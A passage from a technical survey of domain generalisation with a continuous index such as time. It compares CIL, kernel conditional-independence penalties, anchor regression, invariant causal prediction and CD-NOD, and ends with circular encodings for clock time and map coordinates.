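Both steps differ from the objective. The objective contains the squared error of $g$ with a minus sign, so maximizing it over $g$ means making that error smaller, but the ascent step makes it larger. The featurizer's loss lacks the term $-\lambda(g(\Phi(x),y)-t)^2$, so $g$ has no influence on the features. This leaves ordinary training with the additional task of predicting the date, which rewards features that carry information about the date. In the running example, it would favour keeping both shape and colour, since how often they agree depends on the year. The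 version published in 2024 has the same two faults.

An algorithm that follows the objective would update $g$ by descent on its squared error, then update $w$, $\Phi$ and $h$ by descent on the label loss plus $\lambda$ times the difference between the two squared errors. Like CIDA's alternating training, it would still be unstable, with $g$ in place of the discriminator.

The accuracies below suggest that the code followed the objective, because the additional task does not discourage the network from using colour. However, anyone who implements CIL from the printed algorithm will get a different method.

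### Regressing more than the date itself

The symmetric example needs a penalty that compares more than averages. The simplest fix is to keep CIL and change its target. Lin and colleagues note that their results also hold when $t$ is a vector, so $h$ and $g$ can predict several functions of the date, for example $t$ and $\cos(2\pi t)$. The theorem then guarantees equal averages for each function. In the symmetric example, the wrongly coloured pictures cluster near the two ends of the period, so the cosine is higher on average over them, and the penalty rises from 0 to 0.031.

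With enough functions the penalty becomes complete. Take functions of $t$ that have unit variance and are uncorrelated with each other. Each contributes $\mathrm{Cov}(\tau_k(t), p)^2/(q(1-q))$, and over a full set the contributions add up to

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[p(t)]}{q(1-q)},$$

which is 0.063 for both drifts. This is the variance that REx tries to measure for a rule that follows colour, up to a constant. The noise comes back as well: each function adds about $1/n$ to the measured penalty of an invariant feature, so $K$ functions add $K/n$, about the same as $K$ bins do for REx. Bins are in fact a special case in which each function is 1 inside one interval and 0 elsewhere.

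In this view, CIL has an advantage over binning because it starts from a single smooth function, which is ideal for a steady drift. Because the index is ordered, one can add more functions, from slowly varying to quickly varying, and a few are enough when the drift is gradual. For the rise and fall above, one cosine captures 98.6% of the variance, and a quadratic captures 94%.

Another fix is for $h$ and $g$ to predict a probability distribution for the date, scored by log-likelihood. The gap between their best scores is then the conditional mutual information $I(t; y \mid \Phi(x))$, which is zero exactly when conditional invariance holds. This gap is 0.033 nats for both drifts. Gaussian outputs, as in PCIDA, compare only means and variances. That is enough to detect the dependence in the rise and fall, where the dates have variance 0.071 for correctly coloured pictures and 0.111 for the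 others, and the gap with Gaussian outputs is 0.011 nats.

### Kernel measures of conditional dependence

Kernel methods compare infinitely many functions of the date without listing them. A kernel $k(t,t')$ measures the similarity of two dates and equals the inner product of two long feature vectors, $\psi(t)$ and $\psi(t')$. For suitable kernels, such as the Gaussian, the average of $\psi(t)$ determines the whole distribution of $t$. With two classes and one feature value, the natural generalization of CIL's penalty is

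$$q(1-q)\,\big\|\mathbb{E}[\psi(t) \mid y=+1] - \mathbb{E}[\psi(t) \mid y=-1]\big\|^2,$$

and the choice $\psi(t) = t$ gives back CIL.

*On Distance and Kernel Measures of Conditional Independence* (2019) constructs kernels from distances. With the ordinary distance between dates, measured from $t=0$, the kernel is $k(t,t') = t + t' - |t-t'|$, and the measure can be worked out by hand:

$$\frac{2}{q(1-q)}\int_0^1 D(t)^2\,dt, \qquad D(t) = \int_0^t (p(s)-q)\,ds.$$

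The table compares the repairs on the two drifts. Values in different rows have different units, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Penalty | $0.9-0.4t$ | $0.9-0.4\lvert 2t-1\rvert$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of $t$ (CIL) | 0.0053 | 0 |
| Averages of $t$ and $\cos(2\pi t)$ | 0.0053 | 0.0313 |
| Distance kernel | 0.0127 | 0.0032 |
| Conditional mutual information (nats) | 0.033 | 0.033 |

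The kernel measure is positive for the rise and fall but only a quarter as large as for the steady decline. If the reliability rose and fell ten times within the period instead of once, the measure would drop by another factor of 100, to 0.00003. Kernels are complete in principle, but in practice they give fast drifts little weight. The width of a Gaussian kernel plays the same role as the bin width.

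Two published measures extend this idea to features with many values. The Hilbert–Schmidt conditional independence criterion (HSCIC) compares the joint distribution of two variables with the product of their separate distributions at each value of a third. *A Measure-Theoretic Approach to Kernel Conditional Mean Embeddings* (2020) defines it as

$$\mathrm{HSCIC}(X, Y \mid Z) = \big\|\mu_{XY \mid Z} - \mu_{X \mid Z} \otimes \mu_{Y \mid Z}\big\|,$$

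where each $\mu$ is an average feature vector given $Z$, and proves that it is zero almost surely if and only if $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent. The criterion has a separate value for every value of $Z$, so a training penalty has to average it.

The other measure is the conditional independence regression covariance (CIRCE), which Pogodin, Deka and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Conditionally Invariant Representation Learning*, designed as a training penalty. It builds on a result of Daudin from 1980. In the notation of this section, label and index are independent given the features $z$ if and only if

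$$\mathbb{E}\Big[a(y)\,\big(b(t,z) - \mathbb{E}[b(t,z) \mid z]\big)\Big] = 0$$

for all square-integrable functions $a$ and $b$. If $b(t,z)$ may only be a function of $z$ multiplied by $t$, the condition reduces to $\mathbb{E}[t \mid z, y] = \mathbb{E}[t \mid z]$, which is CIL's condition. The functions that CIL leaves out are those that are not linear in $t$. A kernel version covers them all, and Pogodin and colleagues prove that for sufficiently rich kernels their measure is zero if and only if conditional independence holds.

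### Conditioning on the label instead

Pogodin and colleagues do not apply CIRCE to the condition $y \perp t \mid \Phi(x)$. They want features that are independent of a nuisance variable given the label, which for an index is

$$\Phi(x) \perp t \mid y.$$

In the running example, both conditions keep shape and reject colour. They can give different results when the frequencies of digits or labels change. If writers come to favour high digits, shape still satisfies CIL's condition, but CIRCE penalizes it because the share of positive examples with shape $+1$ rises from 75% to 92%. If instead positive labels rise from 50% to 80% of examples, and writers draw a matching shape for 75% of the labels in every year, the share of positive examples with shape $+1$ stays at 75%. Shape then satisfies CIRCE's condition, but CIL penalizes it because the probability of a positive label given shape $+1$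 rises from 75% to 92%.

The choice of condition depends on how the data arise. If the label is a judgement about the input, the way it depends on the input stays the same, and CIL's condition fits. If the label causes the input, as a disease causes symptoms, the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same instead. Pogodin and colleagues cite an argument of this kind for the second case.

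The direction also determines how much computation is needed. CIRCE needs the average feature vector of the nuisance variable given the label. This does not involve the network, so one can estimate it before training by kernel ridge regression on held-out data. For a Gaussian kernel in favourable conditions, the error of the estimate is of order $1/\sqrt B + 1/M^{1/4}$, where $B$ is the batch size and $M$ the number of held-out examples. HSCIC needs three regressions instead of one. Two of them involve the changing features and must be repeated in every batch, which often has too few examples for a reliable regression. CIL's condition also rules out doing the regression before training, because the conditioning variable is $\Phi(x)$ itself. A kernel version would have to repeat the regression as the features change, much as CIL updates $h$ and $g$ with small gradient steps.

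*Practical Kernel Tests of Conditional Independence* (2024) compares CIRCE with KCI, an older kernel operator that subtracts the conditional mean from both variables instead of one. With exact conditional means the two operators are equal, because subtracting from $t$ its average given $z$ leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with every function of $z$. When the means are estimated and conditional independence holds, the bias of KCI is a product of two regression errors, while the bias of CIRCE comes from a single one. CIRCE is therefore more sensitive to a poor regression, though it requires less computation.

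### No test of conditional independence works for every distribution

A richer measure does not remove the statistical difficulty of the problem. Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no useful test of conditional independence exists without further assumptions. If a test falsely rejects conditional independence with probability at most $\alpha$ for every continuous distribution, then it also rejects with probability at most $\alpha$ for every distribution with conditional dependence. This holds at any sample size, even when the data are bounded.

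The feature that hides the date gives an intuition for the proof. Suppose one feature is colour alone and another is colour with the date written into its far decimal places. Label and date are independent given the second feature, because it fixes the date, but dependent given the first. For any particular test, one can hide the date finely enough that the test rejects about equally often with either feature. A test that rarely rejects when label and date are independent given the feature must then also rarely reject when they are dependent.

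Shah and Peters show that some conditionally dependent distributions are undetectable even though they differ from every conditionally independent one by at least 1/24 in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. The difficulty of detecting dependence therefore isn't limited to distributions that are close to independent ones.

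The theorem requires a continuous conditioning variable, but the two variables under test may be discrete. It therefore applies to CIL's condition with a neural featurizer, whose output is continuous, even when the label has two classes. It does not apply to the running example, where the features take a handful of values, or to $\Phi(x) \perp t \mid y$ with a few classes. In the latter case, one can test each class separately by shuffling the dates among its examples, and this test has a guaranteed error rate. After training with either kind of penalty, one can therefore check class-conditional invariance with a valid test, but can check CIL's condition on continuous features only by assuming that the date and the label depend on the features reasonably smoothly.

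Shah and Peters propose the generalised covariance measure, a test whose assumptions are easier to judge. It regresses each of the two variables on the conditioning variable and measures the covariance of the residuals. The test is valid if the product of the two mean squared regression errors shrinks faster than $1/n$. In the running example it would miss colour. Among pictures with colour $+1$, positive labels become rarer with time, and among those with colour $-1$ they become more common, so the covariances have opposite signs and cancel. CIL squares the difference at each feature value, which prevents the cancellation.

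Testing the residuals for full independence instead can wrongly reject conditional independence. Shah and Peters give an example in which $X$ and $Y$ are each the product of $Z$ and their own independent noise. $X$ and $Y$ are conditionally independent given $Z$, but both residuals are large when $Z$ is large, so the test rejects.

### Accuracy on synthetic data

Lin and colleagues test CIL on continuous coloured MNIST and on a 2,000-example dataset they call the logit data. Both datasets are synthetic with gradual drift, and both were also used to test the effect of varying the number of bins. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets. There were three runs for the logit data and five for coloured MNIST. For methods that need groups, the baseline column uses the number of bins with the best test accuracy, which favours the baselines.

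| Data | Drift | ERM | Best baseline | CIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | linear | 25.3 (2.0) | REx, 4 bins: 55.8 (12.5) | 61.0 (6.6) |
| Logit | sine | 36.2 (3.1) | IRMv1, 4 bins: 69.9 (2.4) | 76.3 (5.0) |
| Coloured MNIST | linear | 13.5 (0.3) | Diversify: 50.1 (0.1) | 57.2 (6.9) |
| Coloured MNIST | sine | 16.1 (1.0) | REx, 4 bins: 55.0 (1.7) | 59.5 (8.7) |
| Coloured MNIST, frozen features | linear | 10.6 (0.1) | IRMv1, 8 bins: 52.1 (1.2) | 62.2 (1.4) |
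| Coloured MNIST, frozen features | sine | 10.6 (0.2) | REx, 4 bins: 62.2 (0.2) | 67.8 (0.4) |

On the logit data with linear drift, CIL scores 60.95%, compared with 55.39% (6.87) for IRMv1 at its best split and 55.80% for REx. Over three runs, CIL's lead is about one standard error against IRMv1 and less against REx, so it could easily be chance. Under sine drift, its lead over IRMv1 is about two standard errors.

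It is hard to say how close CIL comes to the best possible result on these data, because Lin and colleagues do not state the noise level. They also define the labels as 0 and 1 but create disagreement by flipping the label's sign, which does not change class 0. If the labels were $-1$ and $+1$, an invariant model could reach at most 90%. Some entries in the detailed logit results also look like copying errors. The same value, 42.73 (11.47), appears at 50 bins for both IRMv1 under sine drift and REx under linear drift, and REx's 41.87 (0.48) at 100 bins is identical to its result on coloured MNIST.

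On continuous coloured MNIST, a classifier that uses only the digit can reach 75% accuracy. CIL reaches 57.2% under linear drift and 59.5% under sine drift, much closer to guessing than to 75%. It beats the best baseline by 7.1 points under linear drift, a little over two standard errors, and by 4.5 points under sine drift, about one standard error. Lin and colleagues attribute the large spread to overfitting in densely connected networks. But under linear drift CIL's training accuracy is also only 57%, so the classifier has not memorized the labels. The overfitting may be in $g$ instead. If $g$ memorizes dates with the help of the labels, every informative feature incurs a penalty, and with a penalty weight of 8,000 the loss would be lowest when the network keeps little information of any kind.

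As a remedy, Lin and colleagues trained only a linear layer on features from a fixed, pretrained ResNet18 image network, for both CIL and the baselines. The last two rows of the table show the results. Since CIL's penalty depends only on $\Phi$, the linear layer must have acted as the featurizer. The spread between runs fell to about one point, and CIL led by 10.1 and 5.6 points, many times the standard error. This is the strongest evidence for the method on synthetic data, although CIL still fell 13 and 7 points short of the ceiling.

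The sine results do not settle whether the zero-penalty problem occurs in practice, because Lin and colleagues plot the curves without giving a formula, and the straight-line trend in a sine wave depends on where it starts and how many periods it covers. A fair test would use a drift that rises and falls symmetrically within the training period and compare CIL with a version that also predicts a cosine of the date.

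## Prediction errors that are unrelated to the index

CIL needs a label with a few classes. Statisticians had already worked with a numeric environment variable in regression problems, where the label is a number and the input is a short list of named measurements. Many of their methods examine the prediction error $r = y - f(x)$. A model that relies on a changing relation often makes errors that change as well, so these methods look for models whose errors are unrelated to the index. In its simplest form the requirement concerns only the average error:

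$$\mathbb{E}[\,y - f(x) \mid t\,] = 0 \quad \text{for every } t.$$

Conditional invariance implies this condition. If $y \perp t \mid \Phi(x)$ and the model predicts $\mathbb{E}[y \mid \Phi(x)]$, its errors average zero at every index value. The converse is false. In the running example, classes, shapes and colours are balanced in every year, so the errors of any linear score $av + bs$ average zero in every year, even if the score uses only colour.

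### Anchor regression

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, build the condition on average errors into least squares. They call the environment variable an anchor and require that no other variable in the system influences it, which holds for time. Let $t$ have mean zero, and let $P_t r$ be the best linear prediction of the error from $t$. Their loss splits the error into this part and the rest:

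$$b^\gamma = \arg\min_b\ \mathbb{E}\big[(r - P_t r)^2\big] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[(P_t r)^2\big], \qquad r = y - x^\top b.$$

With $\gamma = 1$ the two parts add up to the ordinary squared error. With $\gamma = 0$ the method removes the time trend from every variable and fits what remains. As $\gamma$ grows, the solution approaches that of instrumental variables regression, which estimates the effect of $x$ on $y$ only from the variation in $x$ that the index causes. For any $\gamma$, one can compute the solution by multiplying the trend part of every variable by $\sqrt\gamma$ and running ordinary least squares.

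The guarantee assumes a linear causal model in which the index shifts some of the variables, possibly including the label and unobserved variables. Under this model the anchor loss equals the worst mean squared error over a set of shifts whose size grows with $\gamma$. If the index is a single number, these shifts come from moving $t$ up to $\sqrt\gamma$ standard deviations from its training mean, with the drift continuing in a straight line. Anchor regression therefore minimizes the worst error over a known range of dates. This guarantee does not need Lin and colleagues' assumption that the index does not affect the label once the invariant feature is known.

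### A sensor that drifts

Suppose we predict a quantity $y$ from one of its causes, $x_1$, and from a sensor reading, $x_2$, that drifts upwards by one unit a year. The training data cover years 0 to 2 evenly, and $\tau = t - 1$ is the time from the middle of that period:

$$x_1 = \varepsilon_1, \qquad y = x_1 + \varepsilon_y, \qquad x_2 = y + \tau + \varepsilon_2,$$

where all noise terms are independent with variance 1. The part of the error that time explains is $-b_2\tau$, and $\tau$ has variance 1/3. The best weights are

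$$b_2 = \frac{1}{2 + \gamma/3}, \qquad b_1 = 1 - b_2,$$

and the guarantee covers the dates up to $\sqrt{\gamma/3}$ years from year 1.

| $\gamma$ | Weight on $x_1$ | Weight on $x_2$ | Years covered | Average training risk | Risk, year 2 | Risk, year 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 only | 0.58 | 0.75 | 12.75 |
| 1 (least squares) | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 9.51 |
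| 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 to 2 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 6.00 |
| 147 | 0.98 | 0.02 | −6 to 8 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | all | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With $\gamma = 3$, the guarantee covers exactly the training period and barely raises the training risk. Extending it to year 8 raises the risk from 0.57 to 0.96, nearly as much as dropping the sensor would.

The causal weights do not always predict best. Rothenhäusler and colleagues show this with an example in which an unobserved variable $H$ affects both the input and the label. The anchor $A$ takes the values $\pm1$, and $x = A + H + \varepsilon_x$, $y = x + 2H + \varepsilon_y$. The causal coefficient is 1, but least squares gives 1.67 because $x$ is correlated with $H$. If $x$ shifts by 1.8, the mean squared error is 5.0 with the causal coefficient and 4.7 with least squares. Anchor regression with $\gamma = 1.8^2$ gives a coefficient of 1.38 and an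 error of 4.2.

### What the average error misses

A single number $t$ gives one equation, $\mathrm{Cov}(r, t) = 0$, however many weights the model has. If $x_1$ in the sensor example also drifts by one unit a year, so that $x_1 = \tau + \varepsilon_1$, the limit $\gamma \to \infty$ puts a weight of 1/3 on each input. The errors then have the same distribution in every year and a variance of 2/3, lower than the causal model's 1. But the sensor's drift cancels the drift in $x_1$ only while the two stay in proportion. If $x_1$ has returned to its training average by year 8 and the sensor has kept drifting, the risk is 6.1, against 1 for the causal model. Given the prediction, the label still depends on the year, so conditional invariance fails even though the errors are independent of time. *Causal Regularization for Robust Prediction* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for two environments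 with the environment label as the anchor, and gives an example in which anchor regression does not approach the causal coefficients as $\gamma$ grows.

Anchor regression has no effect in the running example. The errors of every linear score average zero in every year, so every $\gamma$ gives the pooled fit $0.35v + 0.49s$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that the coefficients are causal if the solutions for $\gamma = 0$ and $\gamma \to \infty$ coincide, but their theorem does not apply here because it requires the anchor to shift every input, and time shifts neither shape nor colour.

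The projection $P_t$ is also linear in the date, so it can miss a seasonal drift in the average error. As with CIL, one can add other functions of the date, or bins. With one bin per example, the projection reproduces every error and the loss becomes $\gamma$ times the ordinary squared error, so anchor regression becomes least squares for every $\gamma$.

Rothenhäusler and colleagues themselves bin time in their test on bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., using the date as an anchor with one level per day. They predict 17,379 hourly counts from temperature, felt temperature, humidity and wind speed. They split the two years into five consecutive blocks and test on each in turn. They measure quantiles of the daily average squared error, so the 90% quantile describes a bad day. At the best setting, $\gamma \approx 2$, this quantile is about 10% lower than with least squares. They chose that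 setting on the same held-out blocks, so the gain is somewhat optimistic.

There is a theoretical reason for this measure. If inputs, label and a one-dimensional anchor are jointly Gaussian, the anchor loss equals a quantile of the mean squared error given the anchor, and $\gamma$ is the same quantile of a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. The 90% quantile gives $\gamma = 2.7$. Rothenhäusler and colleagues still recommend cross-validation because real data are not Gaussian. They also propose a version with a nonlinear $f$, but only conjecture that it behaves similarly.

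### Invariant causal prediction

Invariant causal prediction (ICP) tests full conditional independence instead of average errors, and its output is a set of variables. The version that Peters and colleagues published in 2016 assumed linear models and labelled environments. Heinze-Deml, Peters and Meinshausen (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Nonlinear Models*, extend it to nonlinear relations and continuous environment variables. For every subset $S$ of the inputs, the method tests the hypothesis

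$$H_{0,S}: \quad y \perp t \mid x_S,$$

and returns the intersection of all subsets that pass. It assumes that the index is neither a direct cause nor an effect of the label, and that there are no hidden variables.

The true set of direct causes $S^*$ satisfies the hypothesis, so a test at level $\alpha$ accepts it with probability at least $1-\alpha$. When it does, the intersection of all accepted sets lies inside $S^*$. The method may miss causes, but with probability at least $1-\alpha$ it includes no false ones.

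In the running example, ICP returns the empty set. The share of positive labels is 50% in every year, so the empty set passes the test. Shape alone also passes, and the intersection of the two is empty. In the earlier variant where writers come to favour high digits, the label frequency drifts too, so the empty set fails. Only shape passes, and ICP returns it. However, the share of positive labels rises by less than 4 points during the two training years, so it takes about 8,500 pictures for that trend to be two standard errors from zero.

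*What Environment Invariance Identifies* (Patel, 2026) describes exactly which sets pass. If no environment changes the mechanism of the label, every set that contains all the label's direct causes and none of its effects is invariant. For only these sets to pass, the environments must rule out every set that contains an effect of the label and every set that leaves out a direct cause. These are separate conditions, and the running example fails the second because the distribution of shape never changes.

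Heinze-Deml and colleagues compare six tests of the hypothesis, and four of them accept a continuous index.

| Test | What it compares | Continuous index |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel | label and index given the inputs, through kernels | yes |
| Residual prediction | whether inputs and index predict the errors of a pooled fit | yes |
| Environment prediction | accuracy in predicting the index with and without the label | yes |
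| Target prediction | accuracy in predicting the label with and without the index | yes |
| Residual distribution | distribution of a pooled fit's errors in each environment | no |
| Conditional quantiles | how often the label exceeds a predicted quantile in each environment | no |

Environment prediction makes the same comparison as CIL's penalty, but on held-out data. Target prediction does not detect a change in only the noise level, because the index does not help predict the label's average.

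In the simulations by Heinze-Deml and colleagues, the residual distribution test was consistently among the best, but it needs discrete environments. For a continuous index they suggest the residual prediction test with random features, which is an extrapolation, since all their experiments used a discrete environment variable. The simulations also show that the method is cautious. All six tests kept the rate of false discoveries near or below the 5% target, but the average overlap between the set found and the true set was only around 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and at most about 0.1 for a target with three causes. For one target, a larger sample lowered the overlap, because small biases in the fitted regressions became significant and the test rejected the true set.

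Heinze-Deml and colleagues' real example concerns fertility rates, with nine candidate causes and the continent as environment. The test accepted three subsets of the candidates with no variable in common, so their intersection, the strict answer, was again empty. Every accepted subset contained infant mortality or mortality under five, which are highly correlated, so at least one of the two should be a cause. To check the method's predictions, they left out one continent at a time and predicted how fertility changed there between 1973 and 2008. Intervals with nominal coverage of 80% contained the true change in 88% of countries, compared with 61% for a random forest on all nine variables. They mention time as another possible environment variable but did not try it.

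### Time order without known environments

Pfister, Bühlmann and Peters (2017), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Sequential Data*, need only the order of the observations. They call a set $S$ invariant if one linear equation holds throughout,

$$y_t = x_t^S \beta + \varepsilon_t, \qquad \varepsilon_t \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2) \ \text{independent over time},$$

while the distribution of the inputs may change at every step. For each set they fit a single regression to all the data and divide the errors by their overall length. If the set is invariant, the distribution of these scaled errors no longer depends on the unknown $\beta$ and $\sigma$. A computer can therefore simulate it from Gaussian noise and compare any test statistic with its simulated values. The false rejection rate approaches the chosen level as the number of simulations grows. Shah and Peters showed that such a guarantee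 is impossible without assumptions, and here the linear Gaussian model supplies them.

The method needs blocks of time only for some statistics. Without blocks, one can detect gradual change by fitting a smooth curve to the errors over time and measuring how far it departs from zero. One can also smooth the squared errors to detect changes in their variance, or use a kernel measure of dependence between errors and time to detect more complicated changes.

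For sudden changes, Pfister and colleagues lay a grid of possible change points over the data, run a separate regression in each resulting block and compare pairs of blocks, without estimating where the true changes lie. Finding change points in all the data first and then running ordinary ICP could invalidate the coverage guarantee. Searching only the label series avoids this problem but may miss changes in the inputs.

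The block comparison detects a change that the plain error plots miss. In their example, $y_t = x_t + \varepsilon_t$ for the first 100 observations and $y_t = -x_t + \varepsilon_t$ for the next 100. The pooled slope is about zero, and the errors have the same mean and variance in both halves. Only the slope of the errors on the inputs changes, from $+1$ to $-1$. One could also detect this without blocks by smoothing the product $r_t x_t$ against time, since the simulation argument holds for any statistic.

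The drift is easier to detect in the running example, because the pooled fit's squared errors grow over the training years and smoothing them is enough to reveal it. The average product of error and colour changes from $+0.16$ in year 0 to $-0.16$ in year 2, which also identifies colour as the feature responsible.

### Time as a variable in the causal graph

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Discovery from Heterogeneous/Nonstationary Data with Independent Changes*, try to recover the whole network of causes instead of the causes of one label. Their method, CD-NOD, adds the time or domain index to the data as an extra variable. The index stands in for the unobserved quantities that drive the changes, such as economic policy in stock data or a subject's attention in brain scans. The method allows hidden common causes if they are smooth functions of time.

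CD-NOD starts with a link between every pair of variables, including the index, and removes links in two rounds of tests:

- It removes the link between a variable and the index if the two are independent given some subset of the other variables. A remaining link marks a variable whose mechanism changes.
- It removes the link between two variables if they are independent given some subset of the others, with or without the index.

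Huang and colleagues prove that if the tests make no errors, the remaining links among the variables are exactly the direct causal ones. The proof assumes faithfulness, meaning that the data contain no independences except those the graph implies. The tests are kernel-based and use the whole dataset, so they don't need time windows.

The changes also help find the direction of a link. Suppose the mechanism of $V$ changes but that of its neighbour $W$ does not, and $W$ is independent of the index given some set of variables. Then $W$ causes $V$ if that set leaves out $V$, and $V$ causes $W$ if the set has to include $V$. When both mechanisms change, Huang and colleagues choose the direction in which the cause and the mechanism producing the effect change more independently of each other. They call this step heuristic.

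In the variant where high digits become more common over time, perfect tests would recover the full graph, in which shape causes the label, the label causes colour, and the mechanisms of shape and colour both change with time. The tests must condition on the index, because pooling the years creates a dependence between shape and colour that would leave a false link in the graph.

The result is less certain with real samples, because each colour's frequency starts at 50% and changes by only 1.5 percentage points over two years. A test of its linear trend needs about 53,000 pictures to reach two standard errors. With fewer pictures, CD-NOD is likely to conclude that colour's mechanism is constant. In the original running example, colour's frequency is exactly constant, which violates faithfulness, so more data would not help.

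*CDANs* (2023) extends the approach to time series in which past values are also causes. It first looks for these delayed causes, then searches the remaining links for changing mechanisms, again assuming that these mechanisms change smoothly with time.

### Given variables and learned features

ICP and CD-NOD choose among variables that are already named and measured. This fails on images because the same pixels show both the ink's colour and the digit's shape, so no subset of pixels separates the two. CIDA and CIL learn the separation from data.

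The number of subsets to test also grows quickly, from 512 for nine variables to more than a billion for thirty. Anchor regression avoids these tests and could run on a frozen network's features, but its guarantee would then require those features to follow the linear model.

In return, these methods have more concrete guarantees than methods that learn features. If its test is valid, ICP bounds the probability of naming a false cause, and anchor regression gives the worst-case error over a stated range of shifts. CIL's theorem ensures only that average dates match. However, a valid test is hard to get. Patel measured false rejection rates of 49% and 100% for two natural designs with a nominal rate of 5%, and the rate for the best alternative was still too high.

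The newest work uses labelled environments instead of a continuous index. Patel assumes a finite list of environments, each with enough data to estimate its own conditional distribution. *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression* (Zhang, Shen and Zhang, 2026) gives each input either one coefficient shared by all environments or a separate coefficient in each.

Here too, binning time finely could make a spurious input pass as invariant. In a simplified calculation by Zhang and colleagues, each additional environment adds $\tfrac12\log\eta^2$ to the prior log-odds that an input is invariant, where $\eta^2$ is the prior variance of the separate coefficients. With $\eta^2 = 10$, going from 5 bins to 100 adds about 109, but the same data provide no matching increase in the evidence for drift.

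## Clock time, location and indices that were never recorded

A continuous index helps because the distance between two index values indicates how alike the domains are. For some indices, subtracting the raw values gives the wrong distance. Lin and colleagues index their server-load data by the minute of the day, from 0 to 1,439, so subtraction puts the last minute as far as possible from the first, although they are adjacent. Latitude and longitude have similar problems, and many datasets have no recorded index.

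### Hours on a circle

CIDA's discriminator predicts the index from the features and is trained to minimize squared error. If the index is minutes since midnight and an example comes from 00:00, a guess of 23:59 gives a squared error of about 2.07 million, while a guess of noon gives only a quarter of that. If a feature is on from 22:00 to 02:00 and off for the rest of the day, and the data are spread evenly over the day, the average minute is 720 (noon) whether the feature is on or off. The feature therefore doesn't help even the best discriminator predict the index. CIDA missed the snow feature for the same reason.

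The usual remedy places the minutes on a circle:

$$\tau(t) = \Big(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{1440},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{1440}\Big).$$

The squared distance between two times $\Delta$ minutes apart is then $4\sin^2(\pi\Delta/1440)$. It is 0.00002 for 23:59 and 00:00 and has a maximum of 4, for times twelve hours apart.

CIDA accepts a vector as index, so the discriminator can predict both components. By the lemma of Wang and colleagues, its best output is the average of $\tau(t)$ over all examples with the same features, which is a point inside the circle. Since every $\tau(t)$ has length 1, the error that remains at feature value $z$ is

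$$1 - \big\|\mathbb{E}[\tau(t) \mid z]\big\|^2.$$

The encoder is optimal when this average point is the same for every feature value. CIDA penalizes the share of the index's variance that a feature explains. The table shows this share for a feature that is on for four hours a day.

| Feature is on | Raw minutes | Sine and cosine |
|---|---|---|
| 00:00–04:00 | 42% | 18% |
| 04:00–08:00 | 15% | 18% |
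| 10:00–14:00 | 0% | 18% |
| 22:00–02:00 | 0% | 18% |

The penalty depends on where the clock starts if time is encoded as raw minutes, but only on how concentrated the feature is if time is encoded as a point on a circle. The same holds for CIL. If colour's reliability follows a daily sine wave, a regressor on raw time captures a share of that variation that depends on the phase, as with the seasonal drift, while a regressor on the sine and cosine together always captures all of it.

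One pair of components still captures only one cycle per day. If a feature is on from 07:00 to 09:00 and from 19:00 to 21:00, the average point is the centre of the circle both when the feature is on and when it is off, so the penalty is zero. Adding $\cos(4\pi t/1440)$ and $\sin(4\pi t/1440)$ to the index lets the penalty detect the feature, which explains 18% of the variance of these two components and so 9% of the variance of all four. Replacing the squared error with the likelihood of a von Mises distribution, the analogue of the normal distribution for angles, would still miss the feature, because its best fit also depends only on the average point.

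The encoding also changes what interpolation means. If the training data cover 08:00 to 20:00, raw minutes put 07:00 and 21:00 beyond opposite ends of the range. On the circle, both times fall in a single twelve-hour gap with data on both sides. Wang and colleagues define extrapolation for a vector index as testing outside the convex hull of the training indices, the smallest convex region that contains them. That definition doesn't work here because no point on a circle lies in the convex hull of other points on it. Even 12:01 would count as extrapolation for a model trained on 12:00 and 12:02. The distance along the circle to the nearest training time is a better guide.

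Rotation angles have the same structure. In the Rotating MNIST experiment, the model without adaptation is trained on angles of 0 to 45 degrees. Its accuracy is 81.4% between 45 and 90 degrees and 81.1% between 315 and 360, but only 30% to 41% in the intervals from 90 to 315. The first and last test intervals are therefore about equally close to the training data.

### Trend, season and breaks in the calendar

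A date combines a position in a long trend, a position in the year and a place before or after events such as the installation of a new scanner. One can give the index a component for each, but someone has to choose their relative weights. With weight $a$ on the trend and $b$ on the season, the squared distance between two dates $\Delta$ years apart is

$$a^2\Delta^2 + 4b^2\sin^2(\pi\Delta).$$

Consecutive Januaries are closer together than a January and the following July if $a$ is less than about $2.3\,b$. With seasonal components of weight 1, this condition holds when the trend component counts years but fails by a wide margin when it counts days.

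Short records can't separate a trend from a seasonal cycle. From January to June, the correlation between the date and the seasonal cosine is $-0.99$. A feature that becomes less reliable over those months may be following a seasonal cycle and recover by December, or it may be in long-term decline. Both explanations fit the training data almost equally well.

A linear trend in the date can miss much of an abrupt break. Suppose that the reliability of colour drops once and stays down for the last fraction $f$ of the training period. The trend captures a share $3f(1-f)$ of the variance of this step, which is 75% for a break in the middle but only 27% for one at the start of the last tenth. If the date of the break is known, a component that is 0 before it and 1 after it captures all of the variance. The block comparisons of Pfister and colleagues can be used to look for breaks with unknown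 dates. No encoding helps with a break that happens after the training data end.

### Coordinates on a map

Longitude has the same kind of seam as clock time, since 179° and −179° are only two degrees apart. A degree of longitude also shrinks from about 111 km at the equator to 56 km at 60° north. The equivalent of the clock encoding turns latitude $\phi$ and longitude $\lambda$ into a point on a sphere,

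$$(\cos\phi\cos\lambda,\ \cos\phi\sin\lambda,\ \sin\phi),$$

whose straight-line distances always grow with the distance along the surface. For an area the size of a city, kilometres east and north of a reference point are enough.

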